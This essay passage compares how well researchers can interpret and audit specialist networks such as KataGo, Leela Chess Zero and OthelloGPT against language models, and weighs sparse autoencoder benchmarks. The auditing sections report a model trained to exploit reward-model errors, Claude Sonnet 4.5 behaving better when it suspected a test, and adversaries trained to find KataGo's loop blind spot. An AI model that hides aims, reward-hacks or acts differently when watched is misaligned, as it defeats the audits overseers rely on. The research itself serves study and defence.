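The language model results were less clear. The researchers started with Llama-3.2-1B, a small general model from Meta, removed components to make a specialist in Python code, and then retrained it briefly. This took much less data than training a specialist from scratch or teaching one to imitate a larger model. But removing components at random worked about as well as removing those that seemed least important for Python. They found no separate set of Python neurons to keep, at least with their method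 of ranking neurons.

A specialist made this way might therefore inherit the general model's tangle, with its skills spread over neurons that once served other purposes. Michaud and colleagues did not measure how readable their pruned networks were or what else the Python specialist could still do, so this is an inference. They also call the puzzle "fairly contrived" and note that a self-driving car doesn't need to train on a broad collection of text. AlphaZero, which learned chess through self-play, is another counterexample. The worry applies most to specialists in fields such as programming or law, which draw on much general knowledge.

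### How much researchers have explained so far

The table sets out the main networks, with the most informative published figure for each.

| Network | Domain | Size | Skill | How much researchers explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular-addition transformer | Sums modulo 113 | 1 layer, 512 neurons | Nearly perfect | Nanda and colleagues replaced 433 neurons with formulas and kept the same accuracy |
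| OthelloGPT | Legal Othello moves | 25 million weights | Knows the rules, has no strategy | Singh and colleagues found rules that explain over 70% of the variation for 45% of one layer's neurons |
| Chess-record network | Written chess games | 8 layers | Makes legal moves 99.8% of the time | Karvonen and colleagues rebuilt the board from autoencoder entries with a score of 0.85 out of 1 |
| Leela Chess Zero, older network | Chess | 109 million weights | Rated above 2600 on Lichess without search | Jenner and colleagues predicted where its next move would land in 92% of selected puzzles |
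| Leela Chess Zero, BT4 | Chess | 15 layers | Beat a player rated above 2100 in all five games | Lin and colleagues built sparse copies that explain over 60% of the variation in every layer |
| AlphaZero | Chess | 20 layers | Superhuman with search | McGrath and colleagues predicted over 75% of the variation in a standard evaluation |
| Leela Zero | Go | 47 million weights | Strong | 154 components reproduced 31.5% of one stone's effect on a move |
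| ESM-2, smallest version | Protein sequences | 8 million weights | No human equivalent | Simon and Zou matched under 20% of features to database concepts |
| InceptionV1 | Photographs, 1,000 labels | 6.8 million weights | No comparison made | Olah's team understood about 3,000 of 10,000 neurons "quite well" |
| Chinchilla | General text | 70 billion weights | 68% on a multiple-choice exam | Lieberum and colleagues found 45 components with 80% of the direct effect on one task |
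| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | General text | Undisclosed | Strong in many fields | Gurnee and colleagues named word directions that hold at most 10% of the variation |

The figures in the last column measure different things, so they shouldn't be used to rank the networks. Jenner and colleagues' 92% concerns one fact. The 10% for Claude is a share of everything in its activations. By that standard, finding only the landing square would explain a far smaller share of the older chess network.

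Shi and colleagues sort interpretability claims into six levels, from showing that a layer contains a feature to explaining the network's computation. A successful probe, such as McGrath and colleagues' for AlphaZero, belongs near the bottom. The higher levels require interventions, and Nanda and colleagues' replacement of neurons is close to the top. Figures based on autoencoders need particular care, because Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common tests.

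Size alone does not determine which networks in the table are easier to read. InceptionV1 and the smallest ESM-2 have fewer weights than OthelloGPT, but most of their contents lack a good description. Their domains are far richer than a 64-square board, so they may have to fit more features into a smaller network.

### An experiment that would separate the three

Researchers could settle much of this by training a family of transformers on written chess games. At each of several widths, they would train one network on chess alone, another on chess and other board games, and a third on chess mixed with ordinary text. They would save copies throughout training and compare those with the same chess rating, varying either breadth or width while holding the other fixed. Each combination would need several runs, because Michaud and colleagues found that entanglement depends on the random starting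 weights.

Every network would need the same test, such as measuring how many rating points it loses when only the labelled part of its activations is kept. The people writing the labels should not know which network they are examining, and they should have the same time and the same dictionary size for each layer width. If breadth makes a network hard to read, the mixed networks would lose more points than chess-only networks of the same width and rating. If capability does, the loss would grow with rating among networks of the same width, whatever else they had learned.

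Matching the networks by stopping training early could distort the comparison. A wide network stopped at an average club player's rating may be full of half-formed features, while a narrow one with the same rating may have finished learning. Comparing the networks at the end of training as well would help to reveal this, although they would no longer have equal skill. The strongest networks would be the hardest to match. If only wide networks can play above human level without search, size and capability would again rise together at the level where Olah expects concepts to become alien.

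## What an audit of a specialist can and cannot establish

A regulator might ask an auditor to explain a known failure, find an unknown one, or give grounds for believing that none remains. The study of BT4's missed checkmate explained a known failure, because the researchers started from a position in which they knew the right move. To find an unknown failure, an auditor has to decide where to look, and grounds for believing that none remains have to cover cases that nobody examined.

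Failures can be easier to identify in a specialist. A Go engine fails when it loses a game, and a program can count losses without human judgement. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) sets two practical standards for a Go engine: it should not make game-losing blunders that a human would avoid, and training an opponent to beat it should take a lot of computation. Other specialists are harder to score. For example, checking a protein model's prediction that two molecules will bind may require a laboratory test.

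A game engine also cannot behave well only during an audit. Its network receives only the position, so it gives the same answer to a position in a test as in a tournament. A developer could still plant a weakness, such as a bad response to one rare pattern of stones, but the engine could not detect an audit and suppress the weakness.

### Training an opponent to beat KataGo

KataGo, the engine whose stone patterns puzzled professional players, was released in 2019 and is the strongest open-source Go program. It trains and searches much as AlphaZero does. Researchers measure its search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second program, called an adversary, solely to beat KataGo.

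The adversary started with random weights and played against frozen copies of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it ran KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so the researchers had to be able to run the network on any position but did not need to see its weights. They started with early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the adversary improved.

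The first adversary won by tricking KataGo, which was playing without search, into passing too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and KataGo passed while it was behind under the scoring rules it had trained with. The adversary won 99.9% of its games after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing until passing could no longer change the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

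The old opponent lost 1,000 games in a row to the repaired engine, which is good evidence that it would almost never win. If an opponent wins each game with probability p, the chance that it loses 1,000 in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 0.3%. But this evidence applies only to that opponent. When Wang and colleagues repeated the training against the repaired engine, the new adversary beat it in all 1,048 games without search. An auditor who stopped after the first test would have missed this weakness.

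The new adversary placed a small group of stones that seemed lost, and KataGo surrounded it with a chain that eventually closed into a loop. The adversary then slowly surrounded the loop from outside and captured it. KataGo could have saved the loop with moves that someone with a few months' experience might find. For most of the game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 99%, often until one move before the capture.

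More search made KataGo harder to beat, but the adversary still won most games. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting that the researchers estimate is already much stronger than the best human players. It won 82% of 50 games at a million visits and 72% of 50 at ten million. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on expensive home hardware.

The adversary was otherwise a poor Go player. A novice on the team beat it, and it had a beginner's rank after more than 2,300 games on a public server. But its method was simple enough for people to copy. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned it from the adversary's games and, without a computer's help, beat a top-ranked KataGo program on the same server more than 90% of the time. He won even after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost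 never lose. He also beat Leela Zero.

Wang and colleagues found the flaw in KataGo through adversarial search. They did not know about it until they had trained the adversary, and they looked inside the network only afterwards. Many professional players had studied with KataGo for years, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited it this way.

An auditor who began by interpreting the network might well have missed this flaw. David Wu, KataGo's creator, estimates that large loops whose safety is in doubt occur in fewer than 0.1% of ordinary games. If the auditor found a feature that seemed to mean "this group is safe" and checked that label on 10,000 ordinary games, fewer than ten would contain such a loop, and the label's errors in those games would look like noise.

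### Why a closed loop might mislead the network

In Go, a connected group of stones is captured when the opponent fills all of its liberties, the empty points next to it. An eye is an empty point or small area that the group encloses. A group with two eyes is permanently safe because the opponent can never fill both.

In the comments on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, an online post about the attack, Wu proposed a hypothesis about the flaw. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each step of calculation passes information only between neighbouring points. To count a group's liberties, the network could learn to pass a running total along the chain of stones. For example, a total of three liberties could reach a stone from the east, increase by one for that stone's own liberty, and continue west as four.

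This works when the chain has branches but no loop, because each total stops at the end of a branch. In a loop, a total can return to where it started and go around again. If a ring of stones has four liberties, a total that goes around it three times will reach 12. To avoid this, the network would need to keep track of which stones it had already counted. That takes more of its capacity, and training on ordinary games puts little pressure on it to learn this.

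When Wu edited positions to break the loop, KataGo's misjudgement disappeared, even if the stones inside remained surrounded. Leela Zero and two other engines also badly misjudged the loops he tested. Wu said he was over 70% confident that the main reason for the flaw was this kind of network together with the rarity of loops, but he had no explicit confirmation.

He has also suggested that researchers look at eyes instead of liberties. A group with two eyes is safe whatever surrounds it, while a group with many liberties can still be in danger. If the network counted one eye twice as it went around the loop, it would treat the group as certainly safe, which fits KataGo's confidence. KataGo's programmers also already include liberty counts in the network's input, which is another reason to doubt the simple explanation based on liberties.

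Wang and colleagues looked for signs of the flaw in KataGo's activations. They made pairs of positions that differed by a stone or two, only one of which contained a closed loop. The best next moves and the safety of every group were the same in both positions, but KataGo's evaluations differed dramatically. In layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels changed across the whole board. When the loop was already broken, moving a stone had no such effect. The same channels also changed after KataGo had trained on positions with loops.

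This is a useful lead but does not confirm Wu's hypothesis. The trained and untrained networks began to differ sharply at about layer 21, so the researchers warn that the channels in layer 26 may not be the root cause. They also compared activations without changing them, so they could not show that these channels cause the misjudgement, and nothing in the channels reveals a count. The researcher who traced ladders in Leela Zero said that she had not examined the attack, and that a group working on liberty counting had made little progress. So far, the evidence for the hypothesis comes from how the engines behave, and nobody has demonstrated the counting error inside one.

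### Defences that worked until someone trained a new opponent

From December 2022, KataGo's developers responded by starting about 0.08% of its training games from positions with loops, many of which Wu had prepared by hand. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 400 games against a new version of KataGo at 1,600 visits. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the new versions, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

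Tseng and colleagues then tested three defences more thoroughly. One was KataGo's own training on positions with loops. Another was an arms race, in which they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, trained an adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this nine times. For the last defence, they replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, the kind of network Kim and colleagues studied in photographs, and trained it from scratch by self-play. A newly trained adversary beat each defended engine in a large share of games, always by attacking a loop:

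| Defended engine | Visits per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of the arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. According to *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary of the project by the research institute FAR.AI, the adversary's win rate against the December 2023 version fell to 27% at 65,536 visits. Each engine in the arms race also learned to win more than 95% of its games against the adversary it had just faced, using a moderate amount of search. But this protection did not extend to new variants of the attack, in which the adversaries changed the size and position of the loop or the shape of the stones inside it. To a human player, these differences are slight, and every variant is about equally easy to defend against.

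Tseng and colleagues also found a weakness unrelated to loops. One adversary set up positions in which KataGo gave away two stones for no benefit. KataGo then needed to take a stone back, but the rule against repeating an earlier position forbade it, so a group of the adversary's stones that had seemed dead survived. KataGo fell for this although its network's input marks the moves that this rule forbids. The adversary won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, but did much worse when KataGo searched more.

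The vision transformer also bears on Wu's hypothesis, because attention lets any point on the board draw on any other in a single step, so the network does not have to pass totals from neighbour to neighbour. It still misjudged loops, and even the original adversary, which had never trained against it, won 2.5% of games when the transformer used 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution is not the cause. They suspect self-play, because an engine that plays only copies of itself rarely faces an opponent able to exploit its blind spots. But a transformer might still learn to count around a loop in the same faulty way, so their result rules out convolution as the explanation but not the counting error.

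Some designs do better against the old attack. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared a purely convolutional network with one that mixes convolution and attention. In 720 games that started with a loop already on the board, the original adversary beat the convolutional network 70.44% of the time and the mixed one 23.91%. Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against the mixed network, and the record of KataGo's defences suggests that one would win more often.

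KataGo has kept improving, and its developers have added support for transformers, which they describe as generally much stronger for the same amount of computation. The tests by Tseng and colleagues go only as far as May 2024, so they do not establish how easily someone could beat the current networks. Greater strength alone offers little reassurance, because KataGo was already far stronger than any human when a beginner-level opponent beat it.

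### Looking for hidden aims in a language model

Auditors of language models have no sign of failure as clear as a lost game. A model may give a harmful answer, or a helpful one for a bad reason, and people can disagree about which they have seen. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a flaw in a model and asking others to find it.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a language model with a hidden objective, which was to exploit errors in the reward models that score answers during training. They then gave the model to four teams that did not know the objective. Three teams could examine the model's weights and training data, with tools that included sparse autoencoders, and they found the objective. The fourth team could only send prompts and read the replies, and it did not find the objective.

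This is good evidence that access matters, but it does not establish how much examining the network helped, because the successful teams also had the training data. Outside auditors of a commercial model may have access to neither. Because the flaw was planted, the exercise measured how well people find a flaw that exists, not how confident they should be when they find none. The OpenAI tests of GPT-6 Astra that used planted hints have the same limit.

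A planted objective is also easier to test than a model's behaviour in ordinary use, because a model may behave differently when it suspects a test. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model sometimes wrote that it suspected a test. Some kinds of misbehaviour became more common when the researchers suppressed activations linked to that suspicion, so the model's good conduct in tests seems to have depended partly on recognising them. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the suppression may have disturbed the model in other ways. Even so, an auditor cannot assume that a model will behave as well in ordinary use as it does in tests.

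### Nanda's case against relying on interpretability

One response is to examine the model's internal computation. Supporters argue that a deceptive system could write whatever its evaluators want to read, but that faking the computation that produces the text would be much harder. Amodei's essay makes a version of this argument. Neel Nanda, who led the study of modular addition, once accepted it but now thinks it holds interpretability and testing from outside to different standards. He agrees that testing from outside is unreliable, but thinks interpretability has problems that are just as basic.

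He gives several reasons. Current tools leave part of each activation unexplained, and no one has a complete, correct account of how a large model works to measure progress against. Some of a model's behaviour may come from tidy mechanisms, and the rest from a long tail of special cases and half-learned patterns. He guesses that deception would come from a tidy mechanism, but he isn't sure. A model might also come to organise its computation in ways the tools cannot read.

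The hardest problem he identifies is proving a negative. Researchers might find a circuit for deception and show what it does, but if they find none, they may have missed it. It is unclear whether they would need to understand 90% of the model or 99.99% before failing to find one was good evidence that none exists. He therefore expects interpretability to be better at showing that a problem exists than at ruling one out.

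Nanda still wants the research to continue, as one check among several. Suppose two checks each miss 10% of deceptive acts. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same act only 1% of the time, but if they miss the same acts, the second check adds nothing. Interpretability could therefore be valuable even when it is no more accurate than reading a model's output, as long as it fails on different cases. He suggests a first layer of probes that take little compute and can trigger slower checks that take more.

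This is an informed opinion about where the research is heading, and Nanda says he is not very confident in it. He is mainly concerned with systems far more capable than people, and he acknowledges that large numbers of AI researchers might find methods he cannot foresee.

Much of his argument also applies to Go engines. The loops belong to a long tail of rare cases, and nobody can prove that KataGo has no other weaknesses. His points about deception don't apply, since KataGo gains nothing by hiding the flaw, but this fatal weakness still persisted through years of public use.

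### Which kind of model is easier to audit

A specialist with exact rules is easier to experiment on once a failure is known. Wang and colleagues could break a loop by moving one stone and confirm that everything else that mattered on the board had stayed the same. Such clean comparisons are rare with a language model, because changing one idea in a paragraph usually changes others. But a language model's internal concepts often have names, as in the Dallas and spider examples, and Nanda thinks interpretability may be especially good at suggesting explanations for odd behaviour that other methods can then check. In Go, people can describe what triggers the failure well enough to teach a beginner, but they still have no confirmed explanation of the mechanism.

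Unknown failures are easier to find in a specialist if the domain has a clear score, because an adversary can search for them automatically. With a language model, someone must first define what counts as a failure, and that definition may leave out the failure that matters. Specialists whose answers must be checked in a laboratory also lose much of this advantage. Inspecting the network's internals has contributed less than automated search. Even in Othello, where a program can label every illegal move, the detector that worked without labelled examples raised far too many false alarms.

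Except at a very small scale, an auditor has no good grounds for believing that either kind of model is free of remaining failures. Nanda and colleagues could run their modular-addition network on all 12,769 possible inputs, and Michaud, Liao and colleagues could prove that an extracted program adds correctly. Go has far too many positions for either approach. An auditor can instead estimate how much computation it takes to beat the engine, but that estimate depends on how hard someone has tried. After nine rounds of defence, one adversary won 42% of games at 65,536 visits, using about a quarter of the computation spent on the engine. A second adversary, trained with less than 5%, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

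## What carries over from specialists to frontier language models

Much of the safety argument for studying chess or protein networks depends on whether the work also helps with frontier language models. Researchers could carry over a method for looking inside a network, a general fact about how networks represent things, or a particular circuit. Methods are the easiest to trace, because researchers have tried sparse autoencoders on many kinds of networks, from OthelloGPT to Claude.

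### From board games to a language benchmark

Karvonen and colleagues checked an autoencoder against a complete list of facts drawn from the rules of chess and Othello. They warned that their scores apply only to those two games, and that developing comparable measures for ordinary language remains a significant challenge. They also noted that a good score does not show that the features are useful for anything else.

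Three of the same researchers then helped build *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for autoencoders trained on language models. The team trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs on two small models, Google's Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M. *SAEBench* cites the board-game tests as a predecessor, but none of its eight measures comes from those tests.

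Without a complete list of facts, each measure covers only a few concepts or one kind of fault. Sparse probing finds the entries that best separate texts with some property, such as positive sentiment, from texts without it, and scores how well they do so. Another measure looks for absorption, in which an entry for words beginning with S is active on 95% of them but misses the rest because other entries cover those words instead. RAVEL copies some of the entries active on "Tokyo" to "Paris". Ideally, the model then places Paris in Japan but still answers that Parisians speak French.

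The usual measure of an autoencoder is how accurately it reconstructs activations for a given number of active entries. In both the board-game and language-model studies, this measure was a poor guide to the autoencoder's other qualities. On Gemma, the Matryoshka design, which nests small dictionaries inside larger ones, reconstructed activations less well than some other designs but did best on five of the eight measures.

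The benefit of larger dictionaries did not fully carry over from board games to Gemma. In chess and Othello, larger dictionaries gave better board scores. On Gemma, they gave better reconstructions and more accurate automatic labels, but most designs became worse at separating concepts. The researchers suspect that large dictionaries split a concept into fragments.

The board-game study had also introduced a training method called p-annealing, which changes the penalty on active entries to

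λ·(f₁(x)ᵖ + f₂(x)ᵖ + … + fₘ(x)ᵖ)

and lowers p from 1 to 0.2 during training. With p at 1, an activation of 4 costs four times as much as an activation of 1. With p at 0.2, it costs only about 1.3 times as much, so the penalty comes close to counting the active entries. On the board games, this method covered about as many facts as the more expensive gated design, although the gated design reconstructed activations better. On Gemma, the gated design again reconstructed better, while p-annealing suffered less from absorption. But when few entries were active, only the oldest of the seven designs reconstructed activations worse than p-annealing did.

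Results did not always carry over between the two language models either. Matryoshka's advantage at removing an unwanted correlation appeared in Gemma but not in Pythia, perhaps because Pythia represents concepts such as professions only weakly.

### Testing the benchmark against known answers

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, also used known answers, this time to check the benchmark itself. He made artificial activations by adding up directions from a list of 16,384, trained 35 autoencoders on them, and compared each one's benchmark scores with how closely its dictionary matched the true directions.

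Sparse probing did reasonably well on this test. With a single entry and a single concept, its rank correlation with the autoencoders' true quality was 0.70, where 1 would mean it ranked them perfectly.

Two other measures failed. Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier that has confused a person's profession with their gender, deletes the entries most closely tied to gender, and checks whether the classifier improves. When Chanin deleted 500 entries, the score's correlation with true quality was −0.64, so better dictionaries tended to score worse. With ten entries deleted, a perfect dictionary scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. Targeted probe perturbation checks whether deleting the entries for one class harms only that class's classifier. With ten entries deleted, its correlation with true quality was about zero. On Gemma, both scores fell during training when he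 deleted 500 entries, so an untrained autoencoder scored higher than a trained one.

Chanin recommends dropping both measures. They were two of the five on which Matryoshka did best, so the case for that design is weaker than it looked in 2025. He cautions that even a measure that passes his checks could give wrong results on a real language model. He built all his artificial features as single directions, so his tests cannot show whether a language model's features are also single directions.

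### The dispute over whether sparse autoencoders are useful

In a 2025 comparison by Google DeepMind, simple probes detected harmful requests better than sparse autoencoders did. This result matters for safety because a company could run such a detector on real traffic and has labelled examples to train a probe on.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues compared the two approaches more widely that year, using 113 sets of labelled text. According to Chanin, logistic regression, a standard linear probe, beat probes built on autoencoder entries when examples were scarce, when some labels were wrong and when the test data differed from the training data. A version of sparse probing that uses the same 113 sets was the most reliable measure Chanin tested.

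The 113-dataset test is also harder to do well on than the original sparse-probing test, which uses only five datasets. The new design in *Shaped SAEs* (2026) beat the available alternatives on the original test at both model layers examined, but was only marginally better than them on the 113 datasets.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) raised the more basic question of whether a good score shows that an autoencoder has learned the network's features at all. They first made artificial activations with 100 dimensions and 3,200 known features, about 20 of which were present at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, four leading autoencoder designs all explained about 71% of the variation. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and almost all of those were the most common ones.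 The fourth, which keeps a fixed number of entries active on every input, recovered 43%.

This test was demanding because the layer, with 20 features in 100 dimensions, was more crowded than the Gemma layer studied later, where 80 to 320 entries were active in 2,304 dimensions. But the features an auditor most needs to find may also be rare, and an autoencoder that misses them could still have a good overall score.

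They then trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B with some parts fixed at random values. In one version, the dictionary directions never changed from their random starting values. In another, they could move only slightly, staying within about 37 degrees of where they started. In a third, the weights that decide which inputs activate each entry were random, and only the thresholds and the directions could learn. If the standard tests detect real features, these handicapped versions should do much worse than a fully trained autoencoder. They did nearly as well, and slightly better on causal editing, which uses RAVEL:

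| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (share of variation explained) | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of automatic labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

An autoencoder with random directions can still learn when to activate each entry, which may be why people and language models can label the entries. Among more than 70,000 entries, some may fit any given concept even if their activation patterns are random. These four scores are therefore not enough to establish that trained autoencoders find anything real, though the result does not prove that they find nothing real.

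The same doubt applies to specialist models. Karvonen's team, and Simon and Zou in their protein study, checked their autoencoders against networks with random or shuffled weights. That control does not show whether the directions in the dictionary are the network's own, which the frozen versions test. Running the frozen versions on OthelloGPT would show whether a score based on a complete list of facts can distinguish the network's own directions from others.

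### A partial reply

Another 2025 benchmark, AxBench, had compared ways of steering a language model towards a chosen concept, such as getting it to bring up baseball in every answer. A second model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The benchmark combines the ratings as

3 / (1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/concept)

The score is the harmonic mean of three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of them makes the whole score zero. Sparse autoencoders scored worse than asking the model to include the concept, and worse than several other simple methods.

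In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that the features had the wrong labels. Earlier work had used labels written by a language model. Jørgensen and Hansen instead used the tags that users gave their posts on 11 Stack Exchange question-and-answer forums. They matched each feature with the tags whose posts activated it most reliably and kept the 50 best matches. They also chose a steering strength for each feature, whereas AxBench had used one strength for all of them.

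On Gemma-2-9B, steering then came close to the result AxBench reported for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of extra weights. Prompting still did better. Jørgensen and Hansen tuned their method on one layer and seven of the forums, and it also worked on a second layer they had not used for tuning.

The comparison with LoRA is loose because prompting also scored higher with the new labels, which suggests that the new concepts were easier and LoRA might have scored higher on them too. Because only the best matches were kept, the result describes an autoencoder's most successful features, not typical ones. The study tested steering, so it does not address DeepMind's result on detection or the check against random directions.

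Jørgensen and Hansen's steering results give some support to using features as explanations. Removing the step that selected features for their effect on the output made little difference, so features chosen only because they matched a tag usually had the expected effect when turned up. But in Haque and colleagues' antibody model, the features that best predicted a gene segment failed to control it. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering a form of "controlled damage" and think it is more useful for research than in products.

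### Facts about how networks represent things

OthelloGPT represents the owner of each disc as a direction in its activations, which researchers can edit. General models have no game board to check their representations against, but similar edits have worked on some of their concepts, such as "spider" and "ant" in Claude.

Liu and Deng (*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, 2026) tested this for many features at once. They calculated from the weights alone which words each autoencoder feature makes a model more likely to produce. In Gemma-2, about a quarter of the features favoured a coherent group of words, such as "freezer", "frozen" and "cold". The researchers then removed 100 of these features, one at a time, at each of several layers in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, and compared the effect with that of removing another feature active at the same point in the text. In 88% to 100%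 of the pairs, depending on the layer, removing the coherent feature changed the score of its main word more than removing the other feature did.

The one-quarter figure depends on cutoffs that Liu and Deng chose. A direction that makes the word "cold" more likely is also a weaker finding than a direction for a disc on E6. OthelloGPT has to infer the disc from earlier moves and then uses it to choose among many squares, whereas the "cold" feature may be little more than a step towards producing that word.

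Some facts can't be represented by a single direction. The modular-addition network, for example, places each number on a circle, and a position on a circle takes two coordinates. In *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues found that language models also arrange the days of the week in a circle. A sparse autoencoder might split such a circle among several entries, each of which would capture only part of it.

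Superposition is harder to confirm in a large model because the main tool for finding it, the autoencoder, is built on the assumption that it exists, and the researcher chooses how many entries the autoencoder's dictionary has. Chanin cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points share only about 30% of their features. So little overlap is hard to explain if each dictionary lists the model's own features, though two incomplete lists could also differ. Superposition remains a good explanation for neurons with several unrelated meanings, but the number of dictionary entries adds little evidence for it.

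### Methods that went back to games

Most methods have moved from language models to game networks. Lin and colleagues used transcoders, developed for language models, to trace moves in the chess network BT4. Erik Jenner, who led the study of look-ahead in an older version of Leela Chess Zero, expected to need new techniques but found that patching and probing were enough.

In his project, he discarded every puzzle that a weaker network could also solve, a method that might be useful more widely. A researcher studying a language model could likewise compare it with a smaller one and examine only the cases that the smaller one gets wrong.

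A method can also behave differently on language models than on specialists. Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, studied the last step of a network, which turns activations into scores for moves or words. This step magnifies some directions much more than others, so an autoencoder trained on the scores concentrates on those directions. Xiao and Wilson removed the magnification before training the autoencoder. In networks that play games, this improved reconstruction of the output scores on average. In language models, it made that reconstruction worse in 17 of 18 settings, although it improved reconstruction of the activations in all 18.

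### Looking for a specialist's circuit in a general model

If a circuit carried over, researchers who had traced it in a small network would know what to look for in a large one. Arithmetic on circles is a promising candidate. Engels and colleagues found that language models with up to 8 billion weights use circular features to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. These models are far smaller than frontier ones, and networks that store days and numbers in the same way may still compute the answer differently. Because of the dispute over the Clock and the Pizza, researchers also don't have one agreed circuit to look for.

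Other resemblances are looser. Leela works out the square of its next move before it chooses the current one, and Claude chooses a rhyme before it writes the line leading up to it, so in both a later step influences an earlier one. But Anthropic's researchers found the rhyming circuit by tracing Claude, without using a chess circuit as a guide. Leela's look-ahead also relies on attention heads that follow how chess pieces move, which have no obvious equivalent in a poem.

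In *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability*, written shortly before January 2025, the researcher Daniel Tan complained that the most interesting circuit found in a language model was still the one for completing sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". He had expected researchers to have mapped many circuits in open models with 7 billion weights by then, but knew of only one method that claimed to have found any in a model of that size. Anthropic's 2025 traces of Claude weaken this complaint, though they cover only a small part of what Claude does.

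### Whether specialists are worth a safety researcher's time

Jenner judged his chess result interesting as science but "only mildly useful for AI safety". He had partly wanted a real example of a network that had learned to search. Safety researchers worry about systems that search for ways to achieve an explicit goal, because such systems could pursue the wrong goal very effectively. Jenner thinks Leela's look-ahead is probably specific to chess, and that the network may choose strong moves without representing the goal of winning.

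He had also assumed that finding evidence of look-ahead would require understanding how the network works. It didn't, and his team learned little about the underlying algorithm. He doubts that such a loose understanding would directly help with safety, though he would still like some researchers to pursue it. He also thinks interpretability as a whole already attracts a large share of the people working on AI's most serious risks.

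Tan's objections extend beyond specialist models. He finds the modular-addition result "cool", but only to the extent that its lessons apply to higher-level reasoning. After six months of working on sparse autoencoders and circuits, he concluded that the insides of models are too messy for current theories. He compares the work to curing diseases by understanding every gene. That approach is powerful when it succeeds, but doctors can often find a treatment sooner by testing what helps. He now prefers experiments on how language models behave, even when they don't explain the mechanism.

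On this view, studying a chess network is an indirect way to understand a language model, because researchers would first have to understand the chess network and then show that the lesson carries over. But the dispute over autoencoders is a reason to keep studying some specialists. Researchers spent years improving scores that partly random autoencoders can nearly match, and for a language model they have no complete list of features to check their results against. Such a list is easy to get for Othello, so researchers can use it to reject bad methods, though a method that works there may still fail on Claude.

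Much also depends on how quickly AI advances. One commenter on Tan's essay wrote that interpretability would clearly be the best approach if there were plenty of time, but that it probably can't scale fast enough to give a deep understanding of the largest systems. Tan agreed that time was the deciding issue. Another researcher, Logan Riggs, had told him that more capable AI would speed up interpretability research enough for it to succeed, but Tan was not convinced.
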